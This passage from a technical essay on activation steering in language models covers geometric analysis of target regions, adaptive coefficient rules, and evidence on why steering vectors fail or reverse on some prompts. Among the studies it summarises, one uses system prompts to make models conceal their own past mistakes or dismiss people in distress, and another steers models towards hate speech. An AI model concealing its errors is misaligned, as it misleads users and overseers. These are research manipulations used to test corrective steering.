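This shortcut depends on convexity. Suppose the target on a line consists of three short intervals around 0, 1 and 3. A common shift can carry any two of the activations 0, 1 and 2 into the target, but no shift can carry all three. If a behaviour occupies several separate regions, as some of the clusters in Shafran and colleagues' model suggest, testing prompts in pairs could miss that no single shift works for all of them.

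### How large a share one vector can bring in

A Gaussian source extends indefinitely, so some of it lies outside a bounded target after any translation. Steering would therefore fail on at least one activation even if the vector worked for 99.99 per cent of them. In practice, the share of activations that a well-chosen vector brings into the target matters more than whether it misses any.

Anderson (1955), in *The integral of a symmetric unimodal function over a symmetric convex set*, proved the theorem that identifies the best vector. Its conditions are that the target is convex and symmetric about its centre, and that the source density is symmetric about its own centre and has a single peak. More exactly, the set of points where the density exceeds any given level must be convex. A Gaussian source satisfies this. Let y be the offset between the centre of the target and the centre of the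 shifted source. In the form that Sherman (1955), in *A Theorem on Convex Sets with Applications*, gives, the theorem states that

share inside at offset ky ≥ share inside at offset y, for every k from 0 to 1

Moving the source straight towards the target's centre therefore never reduces the share inside. The two centres coincide at k = 0, so no vector brings a larger share inside than the one from the source's centre to the target's. If the mean of the positive examples lies at the target's centre and the source has the same mean as the negative examples, that vector is the difference-in-means vector with a coefficient of 1.

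*Gaussian comparison above the median* (Fogarty, 2026) gives a short proof that, for Gaussian sources, no offset puts a larger share inside the target than offset 0 does. The proof converts G(y), the share inside at offset y, to the scale of the standard normal curve, on which 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 16 per cent becomes −1. A deeper result, the Ehrhard–Borell inequality, implies that the share on this scale is a concave function of the offset, meaning that its value halfway between two offsets is at least the average of its values at the two. Because the target and the source are symmetric, the offsets y and −y give the same share. Offset 0 is halfway between them, so G(0) is at least G(y).

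Suppose the source activations have a standard deviation of 2 along a line, and the target extends 1 unit to each side of its centre. With the best vector, 38 per cent of activations land inside the target, 31 per cent undershoot and 31 per cent overshoot. The share inside falls to 34 per cent if the vector is 1 unit too long or too short, and to 24 per cent if it is 2 units off. With the best vector, halving the standard deviation to 1 would raise the share to 68 per cent, and doubling it to 4 would lower it to 20 per cent. In this example, the spread of the source limits success much more than a small error in aim.

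Anderson's theorem also implies that if two Gaussian sources are centred on a symmetric convex target, and one has at least as much variance as the other in every direction, the wider source never has the larger share of its points inside the target. Adding a fixed vector doesn't change a source's spread, so for a given source and target, no vector can exceed a certain maximum share.

For targets without symmetry, a wider spread can help. Suppose the shifted source is centred 1 unit short of a half-space. With a standard deviation of 1, 16 per cent of activations cross the boundary, and with a standard deviation of 2, 31 per cent do. Fogarty proves that, for any closed convex target, a wider source can have a larger share inside the target than a narrower source with the same mean only if that larger share is less than half.

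Fogarty's concavity result also applies to the search for a coefficient, even when the target is not symmetric. For a Gaussian source and a convex target, the share inside cannot fall and then rise again as the coefficient increases, so a search will not get stuck at a local maximum below the best value. This can fail for other sources. Sherman recounts an example by Anderson in which the source density is 3 on a central square and 2 on strips above and below it. Divided by the total mass, his figures show that two shifts each bring about 14 per cent of the source into the target, while the shift halfway between them brings in only 11 per cent. The best shift is still the one that joins the centres, because this source is symmetric and has a single peak in Anderson's sense.

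### The effect of dimension

When the target restricts several directions, an activation has to be close enough to the centre in all of them at once. The table is for source activations that vary independently in each direction with a standard deviation of 1, after the best vector has moved their mean to the centre of the target. It lists the share of activations inside a ball of radius 2 and inside a box that extends 2 units to each side in every direction. The last column gives the radius of a ball that would hold 95 per cent of the activations.

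| Restricted directions | Share inside the ball | Share inside the box | Ball radius for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 86% | 91% | 2.45 |
| 4 | 59% | 83% | 3.08 |
| 10 | 5% | 63% | 4.28 |

The ball's share drops so quickly because the squared distance from the centre is the sum of the squared deviations in all directions. Each direction adds 1 on average, so the average squared distance in ten directions is 10, but points in the ball have a squared distance of at most 4. In twenty directions, only about one activation in 20,000 is inside the ball.

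The box checks each direction separately, so a large deviation in one doesn't reduce the deviation it allows in another. The share of points inside it is 0.954 raised to the number of directions, which falls much more slowly. The success rate therefore depends on whether moderate deviations in different directions can add up to a failure, as well as on the target's width and the number of directions it restricts.

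### Directions that drop out

If the target is a cylinder, only the directions it restricts count towards the number in the table's first column. One translation can carry 86 per cent of the activations into a cylinder that restricts two directions and has a radius of two standard deviations, whether the space has three dimensions or 4,096. Using 4,096 in the first column would overstate the problem, because the table would then imply that steering almost never works.

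Directions in which the target is merely much wider than the source also have almost no effect. Suppose a box extends two standard deviations to each side in ten directions and five in the other 4,086. If only the ten narrow directions were limited, 63 per cent of activations would land inside, and the limits in the other 4,086 together exclude only about 0.2 per cent of these. The number to look up in the table is therefore closer to the number of directions in which the target is tight compared with the source.

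No theorem supplies this number for a real behaviour. The regions that Shafran and colleagues fitted suggest how it could be small. The covariance of region k in their model is

Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

where Wₖ holds the region's ten loadings and Ψ is the noise, which is the same for all regions. Suppose that all source activations came from one region and that the target was another. In any direction perpendicular to the source's ten loadings, the source would have only the shared noise, so it would vary no more than natural activations in the target region do. Any excess spread would have to involve those ten loadings.

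Shafran and colleagues chose ten loadings as a practical compromise between capturing variation and keeping training manageable, so the number is not a measurement of the target. Prompts on many subjects would also start from many regions, and the distances between the centroids of those regions would add to the spread of the source, possibly in far more than ten directions.

### When one vector is enough

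One vector works for all inputs exactly when the erosion is non-empty, which requires the source to be narrow compared with the target. Suppose the target is a ball and the largest distance between any two activations is D. By Jung's theorem, a radius of 0.707 D is large enough in any number of dimensions. A radius below 0.5 D is too small. For radii in between, the result depends on how the activations are arranged.

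A source can be narrow because its prompts are alike. If an engineer steers only customer-service questions in one format, the activations may differ little in the directions the target region restricts. The same vector could fail on a broader set of prompts, even if the target region stays the same. If the model can express a behaviour in many ways, that behaviour's region may be wide enough for a very mixed source.

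The requirement is weaker if a small share of failures is acceptable. For a Gaussian source and a target that restricts one direction, the target must extend 1.96 standard deviations to each side of its centre to contain 95 per cent of activations, and 2.58 to contain 99 per cent. Even at 99 per cent, the chance that 500 independent prompts all succeed is below 1 per cent. Whether a steering vector works therefore depends heavily on whether the application can tolerate a few misses.

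The mean of the steered activations can lie inside the target even when many of them miss it. In the line example, the three activations land at 7, 10 and 13. Their mean is 10, the centre of the target, but 7 and 13 are outside it. Without the middle activation, the mean would still be 10 and every activation would miss.

Average scores can also remain high because many misses are small. In the Gaussian example where 38 per cent land inside, another 30 per cent land no more than 1 unit beyond an edge. If the behaviour fades gradually there, these activations still produce a partial effect. Braun describes steering vectors as effective on average, although their effect on individual samples can be negligible or even opposite to the intended one. Undershoot would produce small effects, but reversed effects are harder to explain this way, because a push that stops short should still move the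 output in the intended direction.

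## What a separate coefficient for each input can and cannot repair

If activations need different coefficients, we can keep the direction v and compute a new α for each activation while the model runs. This can correct any undershoot or overshoot along v, but it can't help an activation that would miss the target region however far it moved along v.

### The gap along v and across it

Let the target region be a ball with centre c and radius r, and let v have length 1. The gap from an activation x to the centre is c − x, and projecting it onto v splits it in two:

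c − x = sv + q

Here s = (c − x) · v is the distance from x to the centre measured along v. The remainder q is perpendicular to v, and its length d is how far the centre lies to the side. Steering changes x to x + αv, so the gap becomes (s − α)v + q. The two parts are at right angles, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the new squared distance from the centre:

(s − α)² + d²

The steered activation lies in the ball when this sum is at most r². Solving for α gives the coefficients that work:

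s − √(r² − d²) ≤ α ≤ s + √(r² − d²)

If d is greater than r, then r² − d² is negative and no coefficient can bring the activation into the target region, because even the best one, α = s, leaves it at distance d from the centre, perpendicular to the steering vector.

In the plane, let c = (10, 0), r = 2 and v = (1, 0). Three starting points give three different results:

| Start | Distance along v (s) | Distance across v (d) | Working coefficients |
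|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 10 | 1 | 8.27 to 11.73 |
| (4, 1) | 6 | 1 | 4.27 to 7.73 |
| (0, 3) | 10 | 3 | None |

The ranges of α that work for (0, 1) and (4, 1) don't overlap, so no shared coefficient brings both points into the ball. Separate coefficients of 10 and 6 move them both to (10, 1), which is inside it. No coefficient works for (0, 3), because the closest it gets is (10, 3), at α = 10, which is still 1 unit outside the ball.

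Any coefficient in the range succeeds, but the middle value, α = s, leaves the most room for error in either direction. The lowest value changes the activation least, which helps if large changes damage the text, but even a slight shortfall then leaves the activation outside the target region.

The condition on d limits how far the direction of v can deviate from the straight path between x and the centre. If x lies at distance D from the centre and v deviates from that path by an angle φ, then d = D sin φ. For an activation outside the ball, a working coefficient therefore exists exactly when sin φ is at most r/D. With a radius of 2, v can be off by up to 30 degrees for an activation 4 units from the centre, but only by 11.5 degrees for one 10 units away. The same v has to meet this condition for every activation. Letting the direction vary with the input would remove the condition, but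 the displacement would then no longer be a multiple of one vector.

### Removing one direction of spread

With a separate coefficient for each activation, it no longer matters where an activation starts along v. Some coefficient moves the activation into the target exactly when its projection onto the subspace perpendicular to v lies within the target's projection onto that subspace. This holds for targets of any shape, and the subspace has one dimension fewer than the original space.

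The table extends the earlier example by giving each input its own coefficient. The source is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every restricted direction, the target is a ball of radius 2, and v points from the source's mean to the ball's centre.

| Restricted directions | Share inside, one coefficient | Share inside, separate coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% |
| 2 | 86% | 95% |
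| 4 | 59% | 74% |
| 10 | 5% | 9% |

Choosing a separate coefficient for each input brings the same share of activations into the target region as removing one restricted direction would. Every activation can therefore reach the region if only one direction is restricted, but with ten restricted directions, 91 per cent still miss even with the best coefficient for each input.

Separate coefficients help much more when most of the spread lies along v. Suppose the target restricts two directions, and the source activations have a standard deviation of 10 along v and 1 across it. The best shared coefficient moves 13 per cent of activations into the target, while separate coefficients move 95 per cent. If the standard deviation is instead 1 along v and 10 across it, the best shared coefficient still moves 13 per cent into the target, but separate coefficients move only 16 per cent.

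When the target is a half-space, a large enough shared coefficient already moves every activation from a bounded source into it, so separate coefficients only reduce how far the activations move. Most published rules for adapting α use such a target, because they locate it with a linear classifier, which bounds it on only one side.

### Steering to a chosen projection

Nobody knows c and r for a real behaviour, so the exact formula is not usable as it stands. An engineer can, however, measure the projection x · v of each activation and compare it with typical projections on examples of the behaviour. A rule can then move the activation to a chosen projection t:

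x' = x + (t − x · v)v

Every activation ends at the same distance along v. If t equals c · v, the coefficient is s, the middle of the working range. If t is wrong by an amount e, the activation still lands in the ball if e² + d² ≤ r². With r = 2, an error of e = 1 reduces the largest allowable sideways distance d from 2 to 1.73.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with a fixed coefficient. They instructed models, in a system prompt placed before the conversation, either to conceal their own past mistakes or to be dismissive of people in distress. They then tested whether steering could restore honesty or compassion.

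To find v for each trait, they let the model answer 50 training examples under both good and bad system prompts and averaged the activations over each answer. Logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear classifier, supplied a direction v and a threshold b that separated the good answers from the bad ones. On average over the layers, this direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the difference-in-means vector, except for honesty in one model, where it was 0.80. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

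Their first adaptive rule, steering to a target projection, leaves an activation alone if x · v is at least b. Otherwise it moves the activation to

t = μ + kσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections of good answers, and k is a setting that the experimenter chooses. The other rule, steering to a mirror projection, also acts only when x · v is below b:

x' = x + 2k(b − x · v)v

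With k = 1, the mirror rule reflects the activation to the same distance on the other side of the threshold. Suppose b is 5 and two activations have projections of 4 and 1. The target rule with a target projection of 9 moves both to 9. The mirror rule with k = 1 moves them to 6 and 9, so the activation that started farther below the threshold ends up farther above it. With k = 4, they land at 12 and 33. The mirror rule multiplies an activation's distance from the threshold by 2k − 1, so when k is above 1 it increases the spread along v among the activations it moves, whereas the target rule removes that spread.

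Neither rule uses the sideways distance d, so both treat (0, 1) and (0, 3) in the plane example identically. Computing the projections takes almost no time. On Llama, generation took about 61 milliseconds per token with or without steering.

### What fixed and adaptive steering recovered

Herbster and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B on 112 new honesty scenarios and 40 new compassion prompts. Another language model gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for the trait and one for coherence. For each method, they chose the layer and setting with the highest trait score among those that kept at least 90 per cent of normal coherence. The table gives the trait scores when they steered all tokens, including the prompt tokens.

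| Model and trait | Good prompt, unsteered | Bad prompt, unsteered | Fixed coefficient | Target projection | Mirror projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 93 | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
| Llama, compassion | 81 | 25 | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen, honesty | 94 | 31 | 80 | 66 | 54 |
| Qwen, compassion | 83 | 20 | 71 | 77 | 78 |

Fixed steering recovered most of the lost honesty and compassion in every case. It was the best method for honesty in Qwen, by a clear margin, and for compassion in Llama. The target rule led by 2 points on honesty in Llama, but that lead is smaller than the margins of error. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fixed steering raised Llama's honesty from 53.6 to 77.1 per cent, compared with 81.2 for the target rule and 75.5 for the mirror rule.

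If the target region were short along v, the target rule should have had a consistent advantage, since it puts every activation it moves at the same projection. The settings that worked best suggest a much longer region. Herbster and colleagues scaled the fixed vector so that a coefficient of 1 covers the gap between the mean projections of good and bad answers. The best coefficients were 2 to 5, so the pushes were several times longer than the gap, as in the factual-recall experiments of Dimakopoulos and colleagues. Herbster and colleagues' best target projections were 24 standard deviations beyond the mean of good answers for compassion and 36 for honesty, and 36 was the highest value they tried.

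These figures somewhat overstate the length of the region. The standard deviation comes from activations averaged over whole answers, which vary less than those of single tokens. An answer may also stay coherent despite a few badly placed activations. In Qwen, when the adaptive rules steered towards compassion, the average projection over the first 50 tokens stayed close to the average for good answers, presumably because those rules moved few tokens. With fixed steering at its strongest setting, it was about 100 standard deviations beyond the average for good answers.

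Fixed steering did most of its damage on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Herbster and colleagues found that the unsteered Llama scored 82.2 per cent, and that fixed steering lowered the score by about 13 points with the honesty vector and about 7 with the compassion vector. Under the mirror rule, the model scored 78.9 per cent with the honesty vector and 82.1 per cent with the compassion vector. Under the target rule, it scored 78.3 per cent with the compassion vector but only 65.8 per cent with the honesty vector, a larger loss than under fixed steering.

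Herbster and colleagues trace this loss to neutral text. In Llama, many activations from ordinary exam questions fall below the honesty threshold, so the target rule moves them although they need no correction. It moves each one all the way to t, even if it was already close to the threshold. The mirror rule also moves these activations, but it barely moves those just below b, which helps to explain why it preserved the exam score better.

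Fixed steering also led to more repetition than the adaptive rules in longer conversations. Over ten turns of a compassion conversation with Llama, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4 to about 18 per cent under fixed steering. It rose less under the target rule and stayed level under the mirror rule. Coherence also declined under fixed steering but not under the adaptive rules. In the honesty conversations, all three methods kept repetition within an answer below 5 per cent, although fixed steering repeated the most from one turn to the next.

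Small changes in the layer or coefficient also sharply reduced the performance of fixed steering, while the adaptive rules worked over a wider range. A small erosion would produce this pattern, because few vectors would then move every activation into the target region. However, the adaptive rules also leave some activations alone, in addition to varying the distance they move the others. Herbster and colleagues did not test a fixed push that acts only below the threshold, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the benefit comes from matching the length of the push to each activation's starting point.

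### The smallest push that meets a condition

Other rules look for the shortest push that satisfies some measurable condition. In *PIXEL*, the condition is an angle. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PIXEL*, require the steered activation to have a cosine similarity of at least τ with v. Write a for the projection x · v and h for the length of the remainder perpendicular to v. Steering raises a to a + α and leaves h unchanged, so the cosine similarity becomes

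(a + α) / √((a + α)² + h²)

Setting this equal to τ and solving gives the smallest sufficient coefficient:

α = max(0, hτ/√(1 − τ²) − a)

With τ = 0.8, the fraction τ/√(1 − τ²) is 4/3. The coefficients needed in the plane example are then 4/3 for (0, 1), zero for (4, 1) and 4 for (0, 3). All three points succeed, including (0, 3), which no coefficient could bring into the ball.

They succeed because their target, the set of activations within a given angle of v, is a cone that starts at the origin and widens without end. Every line in the direction of v eventually enters this cone and stays inside, so no activation can miss it sideways or overshoot it. An activation with a large sideways component just needs a larger coefficient. In the plane example, however, none of the three steered points comes within 6 units of the ball's centre. Reaching the required angle therefore does not show that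 an activation has reached a bounded region.

Measuring angles makes sense because language models rescale activations before using them. But the angle to v can also become too small, since Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that a long enough push along v makes the model ignore the prompt. The usable region is therefore the cone minus a narrower cone around v. Taking the smallest sufficient α keeps the activation at the outer boundary, away from the narrower cone, but leaves no margin if the chosen τ is slightly too low.

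Yu and colleagues report that PIXEL outperforms existing steering methods on three open models. PIXEL also adjusts the direction to each input and searches for the best layers and token position, so its results don't isolate the effect of the adaptive strength.

A classifier's output can serve as the condition instead. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, train a logistic classifier, or probe, to estimate the probability that an activation expresses a concept. The probe computes a score w · x + b and converts it into a probability, and v is w rescaled to length 1. A probability of 0.9999 corresponds to a score of 9.21. The smallest push that reaches it is

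α = max(0, (9.21 − w · x − b) / ‖w‖)

This is the half-space formula applied to one activation at a time. Gao and colleagues used it to steer towards and away from concepts such as sarcasm, hate speech and positive sentiment, with 64 prompts at up to 26 layers. The required strength varied widely within each of the eight combinations of concept and direction, with medians from 3.6 to 12.4 and maxima from 67.5 to 249. For steering away from hate speech, the median was 4.7, but one case in ten required more than about 24.5, and the maximum was 249.

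The published figures pool measurements from all the layers, each taken for one prompt at one layer, so the long tail doesn't establish how much the coefficients would vary at the one layer where an engineer usually steers. Late layers tended to have the most extreme values, and steering at one layer also changes the activations that later layers receive. If the same variation occurred between prompts at a single layer, a fixed coefficient large enough for all of them would push a typical activation about fifty times farther than necessary.

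The probe's score reached its target in every case, as the formula guarantees, but the text did not always show the intended behaviour. In one example of steering towards hate speech, the model wrote, "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society." The activation had crossed the probe's threshold without producing the behaviour, so the region where the behaviour appears cannot be the half-space the probe defines.

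Gao and colleagues acknowledge that success on the probe doesn't guarantee good output, so they had a language model grade open-ended texts about films. Their vectors produced the intended sentiment more strongly than a competing method's did. Both methods set the strength with the same adaptive formula, so this test compares the vectors' directions, not adaptive coefficients with constant ones.

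### Scaling the push by a classifier's confidence

A classifier can also decide how much of a fixed push to apply. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train one at each layer to separate activations with an unwanted behaviour, such as toxic language, from neutral ones. For a new activation, its output g(x) is a probability between 0 and 1. If T(x) is the result of any steering method, their rule mixes it with the original:

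x' = (1 − g(x))x + g(x)T(x)

When T adds αv, this simplifies to

x' = x + g(x)αv

Scaling the steering for each input hardly moves an activation that looks neutral but steers one that looks clearly toxic at almost full strength. In one illustration, constant steering towards the concept "pear" produced a pear whatever the prompt, while scaled steering did so only for prompts about fruit. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that scaling improved the balance between reducing toxicity and preserving the model's usefulness.

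The scaling does more to prevent unnecessary pushes than to correct the length of necessary ones. A logistic classifier's probability levels off near 1, so activations with scores of 4 and 8 have probabilities of 0.982 and 0.9997. With α = 10, the rule pushes the first by 9.8 units and the second by 10.0, even if one is much farther from the target region than the other. The method therefore still moves all activations that clearly show the unwanted behaviour by nearly the same vector.

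Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compare it with two alternatives at opposite ends of this range. CAST only switches steering on or off, depending on the cosine similarity between an activation and a reference direction. MERA adjusts the push in proportion to the activation's distance from a classifier's boundary, so it responds to how far the activation must move, at least up to the near edge of the target region.

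### Adaptive strengths against constant ones

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) tests whether such adjustments are worth making. Using OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, it compares two adaptive rules with a constant strength, with strengths that fade during an answer, and with a push that stops after one or five tokens. The tasks are refusing harmful requests, expressing positive sentiment, being polite, and following two different formats for final answers to maths problems. The paper measures how often the model shows the target behaviour and how well it still answers exam or maths questions.

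One of the adaptive rules, ACT, sets the coefficient to 12 × (1 − p), where p is a probe's estimate of the probability that the activation already expresses the concept. The other, DAS, compares the model's next-token predictions with and without strong steering, and increases the coefficient the more they differ, up to a maximum of 2. The DAS coefficient therefore depends on how much steering changes the output, not on a distance in activation space.

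Neither the adaptive rules nor constant steering throughout the answer consistently improved on the short pushes in both behaviour and accuracy, although in several tasks at least one of them produced the target behaviour more often. Steering a single token generally preserved the most accuracy, and steering five gave stronger control with some loss of accuracy.

The comparison put the adaptive rules at a disadvantage. Zhu and Zhu chose the layer and strength of the constant pushes using 50 tuning examples, but they ran ACT and DAS with the numerical settings from the original publications. Those settings may not suit OLMo, whose activations can have a different typical length. The result shows that a tuned constant can compete with an untuned adaptive rule, but it doesn't show that adaptation has no value.

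If a short push is enough to produce a behaviour, the source distribution may need only one activation per prompt. When Zhu and Zhu steered only the last token of a harmful request, the model began its answer with "Sorry" and continued to refuse without further steering. They did not have to move the activations of later tokens, because the model produced those after text that already contained a refusal. Using one activation per prompt removes the variation between the tokens of an answer but leaves the variation between prompts.

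Herbster and colleagues also found that the results depend on which tokens they steer. When they steered only the generated tokens and not the prompt, Llama's honesty score fell from 75 to 38 with the fixed coefficient and from 77 to 42 with the target rule. Qwen's fell from 80 to 45 with the fixed coefficient and from 66 to 47 with the target rule. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the harmful instruction before the model begins to answer. By comparison, when they steered all tokens, switching from the fixed coefficient to the target rule raised the honesty score by 2 points in Llama and lowered it by 14 in Qwen.

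## Whether the starting point explains why steering fails on some prompts

The geometric explanation makes three claims, each stronger than the last: a fixed vector works on some prompts and fails on others, whether it works depends on where the prompt's activation starts, and the start matters because the steered activation overshoots the target region, undershoots it or misses it sideways. Several experiments establish that results vary between prompts. Much less evidence ties this variation to the starting activation, and very little separates misses from other ways the starting activation could matter. Herbster and colleagues found no consistent gain from adjusting the steering strength for each activation instead of using a fixed coefficient, so overshoot and undershoot may not be the main reason fixed vectors fail.

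### How often steering backfires

Early papers on steering mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each prompt separately. They used 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about the opinions and personality of an AI assistant, with the chat models Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. One answer to each question shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The gap

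g = logit of the answer with the behaviour − logit of the other answer

therefore measures how strongly the model leans towards the behaviour. Tan and colleagues recorded g at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. A negative slope means that steering towards the behaviour made it less likely.

The slopes varied widely within every dataset. In the datasets that responded best, most prompts clustered around one positive slope. In weaker datasets, the slopes often formed two clusters, sometimes on opposite sides of zero, and in several datasets almost half the prompts responded in reverse. A badly chosen layer doesn't explain this, because when Tan and colleagues searched all layers again for the ten worst datasets in each model, nearly all still had the same best layer.

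Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets from the same collection with Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each dataset, they added a difference-in-means vector with a coefficient of 1 and measured the change in g on 500 questions not used to build the vector. The average change was positive, but g fell on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. Too few training examples are an unlikely cause, according to Braun's thesis, because for most datasets a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500.

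Braun and colleagues also compared vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some of which placed an instruction or five worked examples before the question. All seven raised g on average and none was clearly the best, even though two vectors for the same behaviour could have a cosine similarity as low as 0.07. Braun then compared the vectors question by question. A question that responded well to one vector did not reliably respond well to another, and for one kind of prompt the correlations with many of the others were negative. He used the same test questions in the same format each time, so the activations before steering were identical. The starting activation alone therefore cannot determine whether steering fails. This is consistent with the geometric explanation, because how far an activation misses the target sideways depends on v as well as on the starting point.

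### Agreement among the training differences

To find out why some datasets respond better to steering than others, Braun and colleagues examined the contrasting pairs used to compute each steering vector v. The difference between the two activations in a pair is δ, and v is the average δ. They measured agreement among the pairs as the average cosine similarity between δ and v. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average steering effects and fewer reversed ones.

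The lengths that Braun reports indicate how far the pairs disagree. In the datasets that responded best, a typical δ was about twice as long as v, and in the worst it was more than four times as long. Adding v to a negative activation therefore leaves it well short of its positive partner:

average of ‖δ − v‖² = average of ‖δ‖² − ‖v‖²

If δ is typically twice as long as v, the remaining distance is about √(4 − 1), or 1.7, times the length of v. If δ is four times as long, the remaining distance is about 3.9 times the length of v. Yet in the six best datasets, g rose on at least 77 per cent of the questions. Steering can evidently help even when the activation ends up far from its positive partner, so the target is unlikely to be a small ball around that partner. A region that is wide in most directions, like a cylinder, fits better. This inference is tentative, because a rise in g doesn't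 establish that an activation has reached the target region.

Agreement measures how similar the difference vectors are across pairs, not how widely the starting activations are scattered. If every starting activation has a partner exactly v away, agreement is perfect, even if the activations are too scattered for a small region to hold all the partners. When agreement is low, the pairs differ by different vectors, so no single v matches them all, however scattered the starting activations are.

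Braun concludes that inconsistent direction, not inconsistent distance, is the main cause of unreliable steering. He observes that the lengths of the differences δ, relative to their mean, vary about as much in datasets that respond well to steering as in those that respond badly. But how far an activation should move along v depends on the projection of δ onto v, which can vary even when the length of δ does not. For example, two differences of length 2, at angles of 30 and 75 degrees to v, have projections of 1.73 and 0.52. A fixed step along v can therefore overshoot or undershoot even when the lengths are similar.

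The comparison of training prompts also casts doubt on whether higher agreement makes steering reliable. Adding an instruction or worked examples raised the agreement among pairs, and with some of these prompts ten pairs were enough to find nearly the final direction for most datasets, but steering didn't become more reliable. Perhaps the instruction shared by all the positive prompts added a common component to every δ without making the behaviour itself more uniform. Braun acknowledges that his evidence is correlational, and suggests that agreement and reliable steering may both result from a behaviour having one coherent direction in the model.

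### Separation along the steering direction

The other predictor compares the positive and negative activations after projecting them onto v. The discriminability index d′ is the distance between their means divided by a pooled standard deviation:

d′ = (m⁺ − m⁻) / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the means of the projections, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. Since the means lie exactly one ‖v‖ apart, d′ is the length of a push with α = 1, measured in standard deviations. A low d′ means the activations are spread widely along v relative to that push. Across the 36 datasets, higher d′ was associated with larger steering effects and fewer reversed ones.

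A bounded target and a half-space would both produce this pattern. Suppose the source is Gaussian. If the target extends half a push to each side of the positive mean, a coefficient of 1 brings 95 per cent of activations inside when d′ is 4, but only 38 per cent when d′ is 1. If the target is instead a half-space with its boundary halfway between the two means, the same push brings 98 per cent inside when d′ is 4 and 69 per cent when d′ is 1. The correlation therefore supports the idea that spread along v matters, but it does not establish that the target has a far edge.

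Braun also found that the positive and negative activations had similarly shaped distributions along v. This counts against the premise that the source is wider than the target, at least in that direction. If the target is as wide as the distribution of positive activations, moving one mean onto the other makes the two distributions nearly coincide.

Braun found another direction that completely separated the two groups, even in a dataset that responded badly to steering. This is weak evidence that the behaviour has a clean direction that averaging missed, because he fitted the direction to 1,000 activations and checked the separation on the same ones. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 1,000 points into two groups, even with random labels.

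In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from pirate speech to personality traits, and had another model grade the text. They found almost no correlation (−0.045) between separation and the average grade. Unlike d′, their measure of separation doesn't divide the gap by the spread, so the same gap counts equally whether the two clouds are narrow or wide. They also describe the measure inconsistently, first as a difference between activations and later as a difference between trait scores. Their result shows that a large raw gap is a poor guide to success, but it doesn't contradict the finding about d′.

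Both of Braun's predictors describe whole datasets, not individual prompts. They also use activations at the answer letter, which the experimenter has filled in. A test prompt stops at the opening bracket before the answer, and steering has to change the activation there. So neither predictor measures the activation a test prompt starts from.

### When a miss would reverse the effect

A ball-shaped target gives a precise condition for backfiring. With s again the gap to the centre along v and d the gap across it, a push of length α changes the squared distance to the centre from s² + d² to (s − α)² + d². For a positive α, this is an increase exactly when

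α > 2s

If the behaviour weakens with distance from the centre, steering weakens it when the push is more than twice as long as the activation's initial distance from the centre along v.

Undershoot cannot meet this condition, so it explains weak effects but not reversed ones. A larger coefficient should strengthen those weak effects. Overshoot can meet the condition. For example, a push of 10 moves an activation from 4 units before the centre to 6 units beyond it, farther away than it started, whereas a push of 5 would leave it only 1 unit away. The sideways distance d is not part of the condition, so it limits how much steering can achieve but doesn't reverse its effect.

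Some activations start beyond the centre, so s is negative and any push moves them farther away. If the source is Gaussian and its standard deviation along v is twice the distance from its mean to the centre, 31 per cent of activations start beyond the centre. The geometric explanation can therefore account for reversed effects on nearly a third of prompts, but only if those effects occur on the prompts with the highest projections onto v before steering.

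Tan and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that overshoot caused most of the reversals they found. Overshoot should become rarer as the range of coefficients narrows, but the overall pattern across datasets barely changed when they recalculated the slopes with maximum coefficients of 0.5 and 1 instead of 1.5. However, they compared datasets, so they could have missed changes on individual prompts. Even 1.5 is small compared with the coefficients of 2 to 5 that worked best for Herbster and colleagues, so experiments in this range are poorly suited to detecting overshoot.

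Bas and Novak tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that the trait grew stronger at first, peaked at low to moderate coefficients, and then faded. Overshoot would produce such a curve, but so would general damage to the text, and the grades for coherence and relevance fell steadily as the coefficient grew. The curves also average over prompts, so they do not show whether different prompts peak at different coefficients, which would have to be the case if the starting point mattered.

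### A helpful direction that changes from place to place

Li, Li and Huang (2026), in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation of reversed effects that doesn't require a far edge. Let f(x) be a score for how strongly the activation x expresses a behaviour. The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which this score rises fastest from x. For a small push,

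f(x + αv) ≈ f(x) + α(∇f(x) · v)

The sign of the dot product therefore determines whether steering helps or backfires. Suppose v = (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient at one activation is (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 0.96 and steering works well. If the gradient at another is (−0.8, 0.6), the dot product is −0.28 and steering backfires. No positive coefficient fixes this as long as the gradient stays the same.

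If the target region is a ball, the helpful direction varies with the starting activation, because the gradient points towards the centre from every side. The direction also varies if the region has a curved boundary but no far edge. Evidence that the helpful direction varies therefore supports the claim that the starting activation matters, but not the claim that fixed vectors fail by missing a bounded region.

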